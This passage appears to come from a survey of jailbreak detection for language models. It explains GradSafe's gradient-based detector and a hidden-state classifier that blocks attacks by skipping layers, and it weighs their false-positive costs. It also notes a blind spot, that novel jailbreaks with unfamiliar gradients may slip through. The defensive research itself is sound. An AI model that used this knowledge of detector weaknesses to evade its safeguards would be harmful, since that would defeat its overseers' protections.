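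Researchers first applied the image detectors to smaller text classifiers, as Tonni and Dras did with LID and NNIF on BERT, and later used LID on prompts for large language models.

A newer approach compares a prompt with a few reference prompts instead of the training data. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) pair each prompt with a reply that agrees to the request and compute the gradient of the model's loss on that reply. They found that jailbreak prompts produce similar gradients on certain parameters, which they call safety-critical, while safe prompts produce different ones. On two sets of test prompts, ToxicChat and XSTest, GradSafe used Llama-2 without further training and detected jailbreaks better than Llama Guard, a model fine-tuned for this purpose on a large dataset.

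GradSafe is closely related to influence functions. If two prompts have similar gradients, a training step that makes the model more likely to comply with one will also make it more likely to comply with the other. GradSafe therefore measures influence without the inverse Hessian, using a few chosen examples. In the tests on GPT-2, gradient similarity predicted the effects of retraining poorly, but GradSafe uses it only to separate two kinds of prompt.

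GradSafe flags a prompt because it resembles known attacks, whereas NNIF flags an input when the training examples that support the prediction are far away. A few examples can therefore be enough for GradSafe, but it could miss a new kind of jailbreak whose gradients don't follow the known pattern.

Other detectors use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers produce as they process a prompt. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) collect these for a set of harmless and jailbreak prompts, reduce them to a small number of shared patterns, and train a simple classifier on how strongly each prompt shows each pattern. The detector then compares a new prompt only with these patterns, so it doesn't have to search for neighbours.

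They also used these scores to stop attacks, by skipping the layers in which a prompt looked most like a jailbreak. On a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Disrupting the other 6% would be a serious drawback for a public chatbot. If one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, the method would disrupt about eight harmless prompts for every attack it blocked.
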